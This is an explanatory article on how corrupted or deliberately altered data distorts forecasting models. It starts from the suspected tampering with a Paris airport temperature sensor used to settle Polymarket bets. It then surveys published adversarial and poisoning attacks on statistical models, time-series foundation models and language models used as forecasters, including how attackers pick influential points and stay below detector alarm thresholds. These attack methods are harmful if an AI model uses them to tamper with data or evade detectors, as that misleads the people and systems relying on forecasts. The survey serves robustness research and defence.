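# Robustness of forecasting models to corrupted extreme inputs and data poisoning

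## How a few observations can decide a forecast

A forecasting model is robust if errors in some of its data change its forecasts only slightly. *Corruption* is any difference between a recorded value and the true one, whether it is accidental, as with a failing sensor or a misplaced decimal point, or deliberate. Statisticians have studied the problem since the 1960s under the name of robust statistics, and computer scientists came to it later through work on the security of machine learning. For many forecasts, the share of the data that is corrupted is a poor measure of the danger, because the forecast depends heavily on a few *edge observations*, which are the latest data points or those with the largest or smallest values. One wrong value among them can change the forecast more than hundreds of wrong values elsewhere.

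### The Paris thermometer

In April 2026 a temperature sensor at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service Météo-France, recorded two spikes that meteorologists found hard to explain as weather. The clearer one came on 15 April. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. On the evening of 6 April the sensor's reading had jumped by about 4 °C, also within 12 minutes. No neighbouring station registered either jump, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper report that relays the French broadcaster BFMTV.

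Polymarket, an online prediction market where people bet on future events, used this one station to settle bets on the daily maximum in Paris. The contracts for the two days drew about $1.4 million in bets, and each attracted more than double the usual volume. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that successful bettors won $14,000 on the first spike and $20,000 on the second. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses blockchain transactions, found that one trader had bought "No" shares shortly before the second spike and made 180 times the stake, as Ta Nea reports. A winning share pays one dollar, so this return implies that the trader paid little more than half a cent per share, a price that low because other traders considered the day's maximum almost settled.

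Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station, examined the sensor data and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system, an offence that carries up to seven years in prison. A popular theory is that someone held a battery-powered hair dryer near the sensor, but that began as speculation among weather enthusiasts. Investigators had not confirmed any cause when Kennedy and colleagues wrote, and no arrest, charge or official finding seems to have become public since, so the tampering is still only suspected. Lilley (2026), in *Were French weather forecasts manipulated in betting scam?*, points out that French news outlets, not Météo-France, made the link to betting. In July the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, as Mamudi (2026) reported in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*,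 but that order doesn't establish what happened to the sensor.

The suspected tampering changed an outcome record, the observation later used to judge forecasts, and nobody has shown that it changed a forecast. If anything, the market price just before the spike was a good forecast. Traders expected the maximum to stay at the level reached that afternoon, and they were very probably right about the air over the airport, but they lost anyway. Grading weather models against that day's record would penalize the accurate ones.

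But a recorded outcome usually becomes an input later. By the next morning, yesterday's maximum temperature is the latest value in a series of daily maxima that a model can use to forecast today's. Years later, unless somebody has removed it, it is still in the sample a climatologist uses to estimate how hot an April day in Paris can get.

How much harm a brief false reading does depends on what the forecaster computes from it. An excess of 5 °C lasting 12 of the day's 1,440 minutes raises the 24-hour mean by 5 × 12/1,440, or about 0.04 °C, which is too little to notice. The reading in Paris took 12 minutes to climb and the excess may have lasted longer, but even a full hour would add only 0.21 °C. The daily maximum there rose from 18.8 to 21.9 °C. That 3.1-degree shift is about 75 times the 0.04 °C change in the mean.

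### Two edges, two moments, two sources

When the Paris spike appeared, it was both the newest reading and the highest of the day. Usually the newest and highest readings are different observations, and either can strongly affect a forecast. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand reads an *input window*, the stretch of past values it uses to make a forecast. The last few hours of that window tend to matter a great deal, even if their values are ordinary. An engineer estimating how high a river could rise cares most about the largest flood on record, even if it happened sixty years ago.

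The damage also depends on when the corruption enters. Forecasters first fit, or train, a model by choosing its internal numbers to match past data, and then use it to forecast. If a bad value enters only during forecasting, the damage lasts as long as that value stays in the input window, and someone who spots it can correct it and rerun the forecast. A bad value that enters during fitting affects the model's internal numbers, so it can distort every later forecast, even those made from clean inputs, until someone refits the model. The same reading can enter both tonight's input window and next year's training data.

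Data corruption can be deliberate or accidental. An *input attack* is a deliberate change to the data that a trained model reads when forecasting. *Data poisoning* is a deliberate change to the data used to train a model. The accidental versions have no special names, though they are surely far more common. Militaries, like gamblers, may have a motive to corrupt data deliberately. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, describes data corruption as a potential military strategy because analysts increasingly hand large bodies of data to AI, and sees implications for civilian uses of data too.

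### Mean, median and maximum

Robust statistics has two standard measures of how much harm bad data can do, and five invented temperatures can illustrate both. Suppose the true readings over a day are 14, 16, 18, 19 and 17 °C, and only the last one is corrupted. In one version, the station records 22 instead of 17, which is roughly what happened in Paris. In the other, somebody also drops the decimal point from "22.0", so the recorded value is 220.

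| Statistic | True sample | 17 recorded as 22 | 17 recorded as 220 | Share of bad values that can move it without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.8 | 17.8 | 57.4 | 1 in 5 |
| Median | 17 | 18 | 18 | 3 in 5 |
| Maximum | 19 | 22 | 220 | 1 in 5 |

The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, moves by only one degree. It is the same whether the false reading is 22 or 220, because either value is among the high readings. The mean rises by one fifth of the error, however large the error is, and the maximum becomes the false reading.

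The last column is the *breakdown point*: the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For a sample of n values,

breakdown point = (smallest m such that replacing m values can move the estimate without limit) / n

For the mean, m is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Even among a million good readings, one sufficiently extreme reading can ruin the mean. Breaking the median of five readings requires replacing three of them. With only two replaced, the median can't exceed 19, the largest true reading. In large samples the median's breakdown point approaches one half. No sensible estimate of a typical value can do better, because once most of the data are false, there is no way to tell from the data alone which part is false.

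The maximum also has a breakdown point of 1/n, but only in one direction. A single false reading can raise it without limit. To lower it without limit, one would have to corrupt every value in the sample, and hiding just the true high of 19 only brings the maximum down to 18, the next reading in line. So inventing an extreme is cheap, and hiding one does damage only up to the gap between the largest value and the runner-up. (That gap can be large, of course. With floods it often is.)

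The breakdown point deals in catastrophes. For small amounts of corruption the more useful measure is the *influence function*, the rate at which an estimate changes as a tiny share of data lands at a given value x. Write F for the distribution of the good data, T(F) for the estimate one gets from it, and δₓ for a distribution with everything at x. Mix a share ε of the second into the first, see how far the estimate moves, and divide by ε:

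IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of { T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F) } / ε

If the good data have mean μ and a fraction ε of the mixture takes the bad value x, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx. This differs from μ by ε(x − μ), so the influence of x on the mean is x − μ. Its size grows without limit as x moves away from μ.

For the median m, the influence is +1/(2f(m)) when x lies above m and −1/(2f(m)) when it lies below, where f(m) is the density of the data at the median, or how tightly they cluster there. A share ε added on the high side moves the median up past a share ε/2 of the good data, which is only a short distance where the data are dense. The influence depends on which side of the median x lies, but not on how far away it is. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve with mean 16.8 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and 1% of the records are 220 °C. The mean rises by about 2 °C and the median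 by about 0.025 °C.

A bad value can have infinite influence on the maximum. Suppose the good data have a true upper limit M. A bad value below M doesn't change the maximum, so its influence is zero. A bad value above M becomes the new maximum, however small ε is. The formula then divides a fixed shift by a number approaching zero, so the influence is infinite. In that sense, the maximum is the most fragile statistic that forecasters regularly use.

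The same effect occurs in real data. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Simon Newcomb made a series of 66 measurements of the speed of light, two of which lie far below the rest. Dropping those two, 3% of the data, moves the mean from 26.2 to 27.75 on the scale statisticians use for the series. This shift is about twice the robust standard error, which estimates how far the mean might be off by chance and is hardly affected by the two low values.

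The median is often a good choice when a forecaster needs a typical value. But a person who has to build a flood wall, or decide whether a hospital needs more cooling, needs to know about the extreme, and the median of the data gives very little information about it. The forecaster then has to rely on a statistic that a few observations can distort.

### Leverage

The latest observations are fragile for a different reason. An error in them can tilt a trend line, which distorts forecasts more the further ahead they go. Say a forecaster fits a straight line to five yearly values by least squares (minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances to the line) and extends it into the future. If the middle value is 5 units too high, the line shifts up by 1 unit and keeps its slope, so every forecast is 1 unit too high. If the last value is 5 units too high instead, the line shifts up by 1 unit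 and also tilts, so the forecast for the next year is 4 units too high. At a *forecast horizon* of five years (five steps ahead), the forecast is 8 units too high, which is more than the original error.

A data point's *leverage* is the weight it has on a fitted line because of its position along the time axis, whatever its recorded value. Points near the ends have more leverage than points near the middle, just as a push near the end of a plank on a pivot tilts it more. A point with high leverage does no harm if its value is right. However, the most recent point is always at the end of the time axis, and it is often the one that people have had the least time to check.

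### Why an adversary is worse than bad luck

A random fault can occur at any time of day. If the Charles de Gaulle sensor had read 5 degrees too high for a few minutes before dawn on 15 April, the false reading would probably have stayed below the day's high of 18.8 °C and left the daily maximum correct. The actual spike began when the temperature was only 1.9 degrees below that high, so any error larger than that was enough to raise the maximum. It also came after the afternoon peak, when a bettor could see what number to beat and the odds against a new high were long. Someone tampering with the sensor would choose that timing, though it doesn't prove intent. According to Lilley, the meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who was among those who reported the anomaly, told BFMTV that one could imagine the work of somebody who understood the sensors well.

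With random error, both the data point and its false value are a matter of chance, while an adversary looks for the point with the most influence and then for the most harmful value that still looks real. That value isn't necessarily the largest one. A record of 220 °C would have been obviously false, whereas 21.9 °C is a believable temperature for Paris in April.

Adversaries also make the usual remedy of collecting more data less effective. Take the mean of 100 readings, each wrong by exactly 1 degree. If each error is independently as likely to be up as down, most of them cancel, and the mean is typically off by 1/√100, or 0.1 degrees. If an adversary pushes all 100 in the same direction, the mean is off by the full degree. An adversary who raises only ten readings by 1 degree each, and leaves the other ninety perfectly accurate, still shifts the mean by 0.1 degrees, as much as random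 errors in all 100 typically do.

Tampering requires a motive and access to the data, and adversaries may not be able to reach the observation they would most like to change. Ordinary faults require neither motive nor access, so over a typical year a forecaster may well lose more to them than to tampering. But past fault rates are a poor guide to future attacks, because attackers go where there is money to be made. On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. (Euronews (2026) gives that date for the second spike, probably by confusion with the switch.) Critics cited by Ta Nea said that this changed nothing, since the market still depended on a single data provider. The switch solved the problem if the cause at Charles de Gaulle was a faulty sensor, but if someone heated the sensor with a hair dryer, they could do the same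 at Le Bourget.

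## Corrupted values at the end of the input window

If the latest value in a series is 20 units too high and every earlier value is correct, the resulting error in the forecast varies widely with the formula used, even among the simplest formulas in common use.

### Four simple forecasters

A *random walk* forecast repeats the latest value at every horizon. If that value is 20 units too high, the forecasts for tomorrow and for next month are also 20 units too high.

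The forecasts of a first-order autoregressive model move towards the long-run mean of the series as the horizon grows. If the mean is μ, the latest value is y and the coefficient is 0.9, the forecast h steps ahead is μ + 0.9^h × (y − μ). An error of 20 in y becomes an error of 20 × 0.9^h in the forecast, which is 18 one step ahead and about 7 ten steps ahead.

*Exponential smoothing* keeps a running level and uses it as the forecast for every horizon. With a weight of 0.3, each new level is 0.3 times the latest value plus 0.7 times the old level. An error of 20 units in the last value therefore shifts every forecast by only 0.3 × 20 = 6 units.

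*Holt's trend method* tracks a slope as well as a level. With weights of 0.3 for the level and 0.1 for the slope, a false value that is 20 units too high raises the level by 6 units and the slope by a tenth of that, 0.6 units per step. The forecast h steps ahead is the level plus h times the slope, so its error is 6 + 0.6h units. From 24 steps ahead onwards, this exceeds the 20-unit error in the false value itself.

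| Forecaster | Error at horizon h | h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Autoregressive, coefficient 0.9 | 20 × 0.9^h | 18 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Holt's method, weights 0.3 and 0.1 | 6 + 0.6h | 6.6 | 12 | 24 |

The false value causes a smaller initial error in exponential smoothing than in the random walk, but the error lasts longer. Once a correct value arrives, the false one no longer affects the random walk forecast, while exponential smoothing is still 4.2 units too high, then 2.9, and so on. These one-step errors, including the first, add up to 6/0.3 = 20, the same as the random walk's single error. Smoothing is still preferable if large errors matter disproportionately more than small ones. The sum of squared errors, for example, is about 71 for smoothing and 400 for the random walk.

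All four methods are linear as long as their weights stay fixed. Doubling the error in the false reading therefore doubles the error it causes in the forecast, regardless of the other values in the series. This means both the forecaster and an attacker can easily predict the damage.

### Computing the best attack on a linear model

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, worked out how an attacker would exploit this. Their forecaster uses an autoregressive model that reads the last d values:

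x_t = θ₁x_{t−1} + θ₂x_{t−2} + … + θ_d x_{t−d}

To forecast further ahead, the forecaster feeds each forecast back into the formula as if it were an observation. The attacker knows the coefficients, sees all d starting values, can change them within some limit, and wants the forecasts to come as close as possible to a target series. This is an input attack, despite the word "poisoning" in the title, because the attacker changes only the starting values and the model stays fixed.

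Their running example has two coefficients, 0.5 and −0.6. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The same formula then gives −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. Now let the attacker add a to Monday's value and b to Tuesday's. Working the changes through the recursion gives these shifts in the forecasts:

- Wednesday: −0.6a + 0.5b
- Thursday: −0.3a − 0.35b
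- Friday: 0.21a − 0.475b

The true values for Monday and Tuesday don't appear in these expressions. An attacker who can move each value by up to 1 unit can raise Friday's forecast by at most 0.685, by adding 1 to Monday and subtracting 1 from Tuesday. Adding 1 to both would lower the forecast by 0.265.

With more values and a longer horizon, the same bookkeeping produces a fixed matrix M, and the forecasts are M(x + δ), where x holds the true starting values and δ the changes. The attacker looks for the δ that minimizes

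(M(x + δ) − t)ᵀ W (M(x + δ) − t)

where t is the target and W sets how much each day matters. This is a squared distance, so as a function of δ it has the shape of a bowl, with no false bottoms in which a search could get stuck. Limits such as "at most β per day" cut a flat-sided region out of the bowl. Finding the lowest point in such a region is a quadratic program, a standard problem that ordinary software solves exactly. A neural network offers no such guarantee, because its error surface can have many dips and an attacker can't be sure of having found the deepest.

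The limits can describe different attackers. Someone who controls a network of hijacked computers can add up to β fake visits a day to a website's traffic, but can't remove real ones. A gas trader with a fixed stock can inflate apparent supply or demand by a limited total. A paper mill can raise or lower its electricity use at a cost. If that cost grows with the square of the change, a formula gives the best attack without a search.

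Keeping the coefficients secret gives little protection. Someone who knows that the model has two coefficients, knows Tuesday's value, and sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74 can find the coefficients by solving two equations.

The model still limits which forecasts the attacker can produce. No change to Monday's and Tuesday's values can produce forecasts of 1, 10 and 10, because the model always forecasts 4.4 for Friday when it forecasts 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday. Limits on how the attacker can change the data also matter. Alfeld and colleagues fitted a five-coefficient model to US natural gas prices from 2014 and simulated two attackers who could only raise past values. The attacker who wanted two upward spikes in the ten-day forecast came very close to the best result the model allowed. The other wanted two dips, and largely produced the second but not the first.

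In a simulation with 1,000 random models, a greedy attacker optimized the newest value first and then worked backwards one value at a time. This did only slightly better than picking the best of 100 random attacks, and both did much worse than choosing all the changes jointly. The values interact through the recursion, so an early choice can make later ones less effective.

### Six foundation models under attack

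Many forecasters now use a *time-series foundation model* instead of fitting a model to their own series. Its developers have pretrained it on many series, and it forecasts new ones without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of these models on eight datasets covering energy, traffic, weather, sales, births and computer operations. In the main tests, each model's input window held 128 values.

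The two main attacks were projected gradient descent and SimBA. Projected gradient descent requires access to the model's internals. It calculates how the forecast responds to each input value, moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, reduces any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this 300 times. SimBA only needs to query the model. It tries small changes in random patterns and keeps those that do harm. Neither attack requires knowing the future values, because the attacker pushes the forecast away from the model's own forecast on clean data.

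The budget lets the attacker alter a fraction r of the values in the window, each by at most ε times the window's variance. The tests used 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for both r and ε. Variance is in squared units, so taken literally this limit depends on whether a temperature series is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The changes are larger than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they call them minimal. Even the smallest r alters 32 of the 128 values, and when r and ε are both 1 and the data have unit variance, every value can move by a full standard deviation. An operator might well notice that on a plot.

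To compare models with different accuracy, they defined the *Relative Error Deviation*:

RED = (error under attack − error on clean data) / (error on clean data)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the attack did not change the error, and a score of 1 means the attack doubled it. Each dataset's score is an average over the different budgets, and the table gives the average of these scores over the eight datasets.

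| Model and version | RED, attack using the model's internals | RED, attack using queries only |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (200 million parameters) | 33.1 | 2.24 |
| TabPFN-TS | could not be run | 1.35 |
| TimeMoE (base) | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Chronos (small) | could not be run | 0.43 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS (x128) | 0.47 | 0.07 |

The attack increased TimesFM's error far more than UniTS's. When the attacker had access to the model's internals, TimesFM's error was multiplied by about 34 on average, and by about 50 on the solar power data. UniTS's error rose by 47% on average, and to about two and a half times the clean level on its worst dataset. When the attacker could only query the model, TimesFM's error more than tripled, while UniTS's rose by about 7%.

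TimeMoE has the lowest score in the column for attacks on the internals, but that score is misleading. An attacker with full access can also run the query-only attack, so no model can be safer against full access than against queries alone. TimeMoE did worse against the query-only attack, so the gradient search missed harmful changes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the model's design, which routes each input through only some of its parts and may disrupt the gradients. The gaps in the column for Chronos and TabPFN-TS have a similar cause. Both models sort values into discrete bins, so there is no smooth gradient to follow, and how they would fare against an attacker with full access remains unknown.

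TimesFM was fragile despite being among the most accurate models on clean data, and Zhang and colleagues point to a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. UniTS is an exception. It was more robust than TimesFM, yet on clean data it matched or nearly matched TimesFM's accuracy on most of the datasets and beat it on one that records electricity transformers. Zhang and colleagues attribute UniTS's robustness to its training on several different tasks, but they didn't test this by training a version without it.

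An attacker can steer a forecast toward a chosen target as well as make it less accurate. When the target was TimesFM's clean forecast plus an upward drift, the attack closed about 80% of the gap between the two. Changing the overall level or trend was easier than changing only one stretch of the forecast. For most models, attempts at such local changes left the forecast further from the target than before.

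#### Where in the window, and how long a window

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the attack objective responded to each position in the window and recorded the 25 most sensitive positions. Across the models, positions close to the forecast consistently appeared most often. The pattern wasn't perfectly smooth. Moirai, for example, was sensitive at particular positions in every dataset, perhaps because it reads its input in blocks. But the pattern was clear enough that in the other tests, whenever they limited the attacker to part of the window, they chose the end.

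When the attacker could alter half the values, extending the input window from 128 to 512 values increased the forecast error more than sevenfold, even though longer windows improve accuracy on clean data. Part of the reason may be that the attacker could also alter four times as many values, 256 instead of 64. An attacker who can only tamper with the last 64 readings might gain much less from a longer window, or nothing.

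Larger models also tended to be more vulnerable to gradient attacks, though not to query-only ones. TimesFM was an exception, with its 200-million-parameter version more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter version.

#### Newer versions

TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai now have successors, including TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0, but no published attack test that names these versions seems to exist. Researchers are still attacking this class of model. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran query-only attacks on TimesFM and two other pretrained forecasters of electricity demand, mainly to test a defence. Their attacker controls some of the smart meters but not the forecasting system, which is fairly realistic.

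The evidence on newer models comes from milder tests. *t₀* (2026), which introduces a foundation model of the same name, tests models with 10% to 75% of the input window hidden. In the hardest case, a series of Covid deaths with 75% of the values missing at random, error rose 4.4-fold for Chronos-2 and 5.7-fold for TiRex, another recent model. On high-frequency operational data, the errors barely changed. But the missing values are marked in the input, so the models can ignore them. Good results here wouldn't show that a model can resist tampering, because false values aren't marked.

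*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults such as sensor shocks, broken links between variables and gaps in the data during an emergency. Among 21 models, the foundation models (TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai) were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile under faults. All the catastrophic failures came from faults that persistently changed how the data behaved. Under faults that only corrupted the observations for a while, as a hair dryer aimed at an airport's temperature sensor would, the models kept roughly the same ranking as on clean data. Choosing a forecaster by its accuracy on clean data may therefore be reasonable if the concern is brief sensor errors, but a bad idea if it is a fault that slowly spreads from one sensor to others.

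Zhao and colleagues also considered the whole window when choosing where to put the fault, rather than assuming that the end matters most. They scored each stretch by whether it contained a change in behaviour, how close it was to a peak or trough, how volatile it was, and how much the forecast changed when they hid it, then put the fault in one of the highest-scoring stretches. In a series with a strong daily cycle, that could easily be the previous day's peak.

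### State-space forecasters and feedback

A *state-space* forecaster compresses the past into a short list of numbers, called the state. It updates the state with each new value, then runs it forward to produce forecasts. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies a neural network of this kind called Spacetime, and finds the exact worst possible attack on a simplified version with only linear layers.

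As in the autoregressive case, the forecasts of the linear version are a fixed matrix H times the input window. Suppose the attacker can add any change to the window whose size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most 1. The largest forecast error this can cause, measured the same way, is the largest singular value of H, which is the largest factor by which H can stretch any vector. The attacker causes this error by using a change of size 1 in the direction that H stretches most.

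The entries of H contain repeated multiplications, like the 0.9^h in the simple autoregressive model. With a coefficient of 0.9, an error of 20 units shrinks to about 7 in ten steps. With 1.1, it grows to about 52. For a matrix, the *spectral radius* corresponds to this coefficient, and the threshold is again 1. If the spectral radius exceeds 1 in the part of the model that feeds forecasts back into the state, the worst-case error can grow exponentially with the horizon. If it exceeds 1 in the part that reads the input, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the window. Because the oldest values pass through the most multiplications, the model can then be most vulnerable to errors at the *start* of the window.

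The experiments support this only in part. Anand and Pappas trained small linear forecasters on a noisy sine wave, and the damage increased with both the window length and the horizon. But in the test that varied the window length, the spectral radius of the part that reads the input was between 0.87 and 0.93, which is in the stable range below 1. The test shows that longer windows can be riskier, as Zhang and colleagues also found, but it is weak evidence for exponential growth.

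### What a real attacker could do

Most of these experiments set a fixed limit on how much the attacker can change the input. This makes models easier to compare, but the limit is somewhat arbitrary. Someone tampering with a meter has to avoid setting off an alarm, which doesn't necessarily mean keeping the changes below half a standard deviation.

Anand and Pappas's attack on Spacetime increases the change step by step and stops when a detector would respond. They tested it on a model that forecasts one customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours, which they had already trained to resist attacks. One detector compared each input with what a neural network had learned to expect, and raised four to five false alarms a month. The attack still increased the average error from 46 to 225 without triggering it. Another detector, which used the size of recent forecast errors, raised only two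 or three false alarms a year. It limited the average error under attack to 108, mainly because the attack had to stop at a much smaller change. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends on the detector as well as the forecasting model, and operators can't make detectors arbitrarily sensitive without getting too many false alarms.

They also showed how to attack without any access to the model. If a forecaster is accurate and roughly linear near the current input, multiplying the whole input window by a constant multiplies the forecast by about the same constant. The attacker picks the constant so that the forecast misses by slightly less than the alarm threshold. On a dataset of US births, this raised the average error from 379 to 922, while a gradient attack left it almost unchanged. However, the gradient attack used a small step size and was weak. The scaling method also requires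 the attacker to know the true values for the period being forecast, so in practice they would have to use a good forecast of their own.

#### One false value in many windows

A model that takes the last 96 hourly values as input and updates its forecast every hour will use each value 96 times, at a different position in the window each time. Most attack methods alter each window separately, so they may make the 3 p.m. reading too high in one window and too low in the next. Someone who tampers with a meter can't do that, because the meter records only one 3 p.m. reading.

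Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, required each value to have the same change in every window that contains it. Their method adds up the gradients from all those windows and moves the value in the direction that does the most harm overall. With changes of up to 10% of each value, the average squared error of four neural forecasters rose by 10.9% on electricity transformer data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. Older attacks did less damage when made consistent by picking one of the conflicting changes to each value at random. Projected gradient descent, for example, raised the error by 4.6%, 5.4% and 1.9% on the same datasets.

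These increases are far below the multiples that Zhang and colleagues reported for TimesFM. The models and budgets differ, so consistency between windows can't explain the whole gap, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about attacks that change each window independently. Even the smaller increases may overstate the damage, because the attack of Su and colleagues uses the full test series, including the outcomes, to choose each change. An attacker who has to falsify the 3 p.m. reading at 3 p.m. doesn't yet know what the later windows will contain. Attacks that Su and colleagues computed on one model and used on another were also weaker, with average increases between 2% and 8%.

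#### Choosing the moment

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, studied a real-time attacker who sees only a recent stretch of data and must decide at each step whether to interfere. The target is a neural network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead, and the attacker has full access to it. The attacker interferes when the model's prediction interval, the range in which the next value should fall, is wider than about 90% of recent ones. This happens in fewer than 10% of the steps, many of them at times of peak demand.

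On one dataset, the selective attack produced errors up to 2.17 times as high as those from an attack that ignores the intervals, and on another, up to 2.42 times as high. These figures count only the steps under attack, and neither is a comparison with clean data. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also describe a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but it normally means that the forecast is uncertain, as when demand is changing quickly. Errors at such moments would probably be larger than average even without an attack, so some of the apparent gain may come from picking hard moments.

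The selective attack was also harder to detect. In one comparison, a detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.37 to 0.17. This is plausible because a small false change is easier to hide when the true values are already fluctuating. The suspected tampering in Paris happened on a calm evening, so the spike stood out, though a bettor would only have needed the record to remain uncorrected until the market paid out.

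### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also forecast a time series by continuing a sequence of its values written as text. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral in this setup. They also attacked Time-LLM, which adapts a language model to time series, and TimeGPT, which was trained on time series rather than text.

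The attack only needs to query the model. It adds a small random signal to the input and checks whether the forecast moves towards a target of pure noise. It uses the result to estimate the harmful direction for each value, then shifts each value in that direction by 2% of the dataset's mean. On traffic data from Istanbul, this raised GPT-4's average error by 56%, while random noise of the same size raised it by 11%. The average error of two conventional neural forecasters rose by only 2% and 4% on the same data.

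However, the results varied a lot. TimeGPT's error rose by 51% on exchange rates but by only 3% on one of the electricity transformer datasets, and in a few cases random noise did slightly more harm than the attack. A shift of 2% is large for a daily exchange rate, which often moves by less than that in a week. The comparison with conventional forecasters isn't quite fair, because they had trained on the full training data for each series, while the general language models hadn't trained on it. The language models in the test are also several generations old now, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

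## How one spike rescales the whole input

Most of the damage in the attack experiments came from values near the end of the input window. A gross error anywhere in the window can also spoil a forecast, even at a position the model gives no weight. This happens because most neural forecasters rescale the window before using it, and every value helps set the scale.

### Why forecasters rescale

A network trained on households that use 1 kilowatt will do badly on a factory that uses 1,000, unless both series are on a common scale. The simplest fix is to subtract one mean and divide by one standard deviation, both computed from all the training data. This stops working when a new series has a different level, or when an old one drifts outside its past range.

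The usual answer is *reversible instance normalization*, or RevIN, which Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed in 2022. It works on one window at a time:

1. Compute the window's mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Replace each value x with x′ = (x − μ)/σ.
3. Let the network produce a scaled forecast ŷ′.
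4. Undo the scaling: ŷ = σŷ′ + μ.

The original version of RevIN also has a learned stretch and shift. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) removed it in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* and found almost no difference. The rest of RevIN had a large effect. They trained a forecaster called PatchTST to predict 24 values from the previous 168, and tested it on electricity customers absent from the training data. The mean squared error was 61.16 with raw data, 23.55 with one global mean and standard deviation, and 0.93 with RevIN. On road traffic, where the series resemble one another more, RevIN did worse than global scaling (7.30 against 6.51).

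Foundation models need rescaling even more, because they have to forecast series with values of any magnitude. Ahmed, Krompass and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, pretrained four small models with different scalings and tested them on datasets not used in training. The average error, as a multiple of a naive forecast's error, was 9.38 without scaling and 1.02 with RevIN. Simply turning rescaling off is therefore not a practical defense against spikes.

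### One value of 550

Suppose a window holds 100 readings. Ninety-nine are correct, with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The other should be 55.0, but somebody dropped the decimal point and recorded it as 550.

mean = (99 × 50 + 550)/100 = 55

variance = {99 × (5² + 5²) + 495²}/100 ≈ 2,500, so the standard deviation is about 50

(The second 5² is there because the correct readings now centre on a point 5 units below the mean.)

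In the clean window, readings of 45 and 55 become −1 and +1. With the spike, they become −0.2 and 0. The spike therefore shrinks the ordinary variation tenfold, including any daily cycle the network could have used. Undoing the scaling then magnifies the network's mistakes. An error of 0.1 in the scaled forecast becomes an error of 5 units instead of 0.5.

Rescaling doesn't destroy any information here. A model that just repeats the latest value gives the same forecast with or without it, because steps 2 and 4 cancel. The trouble is that most models aren't like that, and a linear one shows why. If the scaled forecast is Σwᵢx′ᵢ + b, undoing the scaling gives

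ŷ = Σwᵢxᵢ + (1 − Σwᵢ)μ + bσ

The first term is what the model would compute without rescaling. The other two depend on μ and σ, and a spike changes those by the same amount wherever it occurs in the input. If the weights add up to 0.8, b is 0.1, and the spike falls on a position with zero weight, the forecast still rises by 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 5.5 units, which is more than the normal standard deviation.

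Lengthening the window reduces the distortion only slowly. An error of size Δ in one of n values moves the mean by Δ/n, but the standard deviation becomes roughly Δ/√n once the error dominates. With 400 readings instead of 100, the standard deviation would still be about 25, five times its correct value.

However, an error usually has to be very large to rescale the whole input. A false reading of 65, three standard deviations above the mean, raises the standard deviation only from 5 to 5.2. A spike like the one in Paris would hardly change the scale of a temperature window with a normal day-night cycle. But in a nearly flat window, such as a night of zero output from a solar panel, even a small false reading sets the scale.

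### What each remedy loses

The obvious remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. Other remedies limit or compress large values. For the window with the 550, assuming the correct readings follow a bell curve, they work out as follows:

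| Scaling | Scaled size of an ordinary 5-unit variation | Scaled value of the 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| Median and MAD | 1.0 | 100 |
| Clip at 75, then mean and standard deviation | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Mean and standard deviation, then inverse hyperbolic sine | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Median and MAD, then inverse hyperbolic sine | 0.88 | 5.3 |

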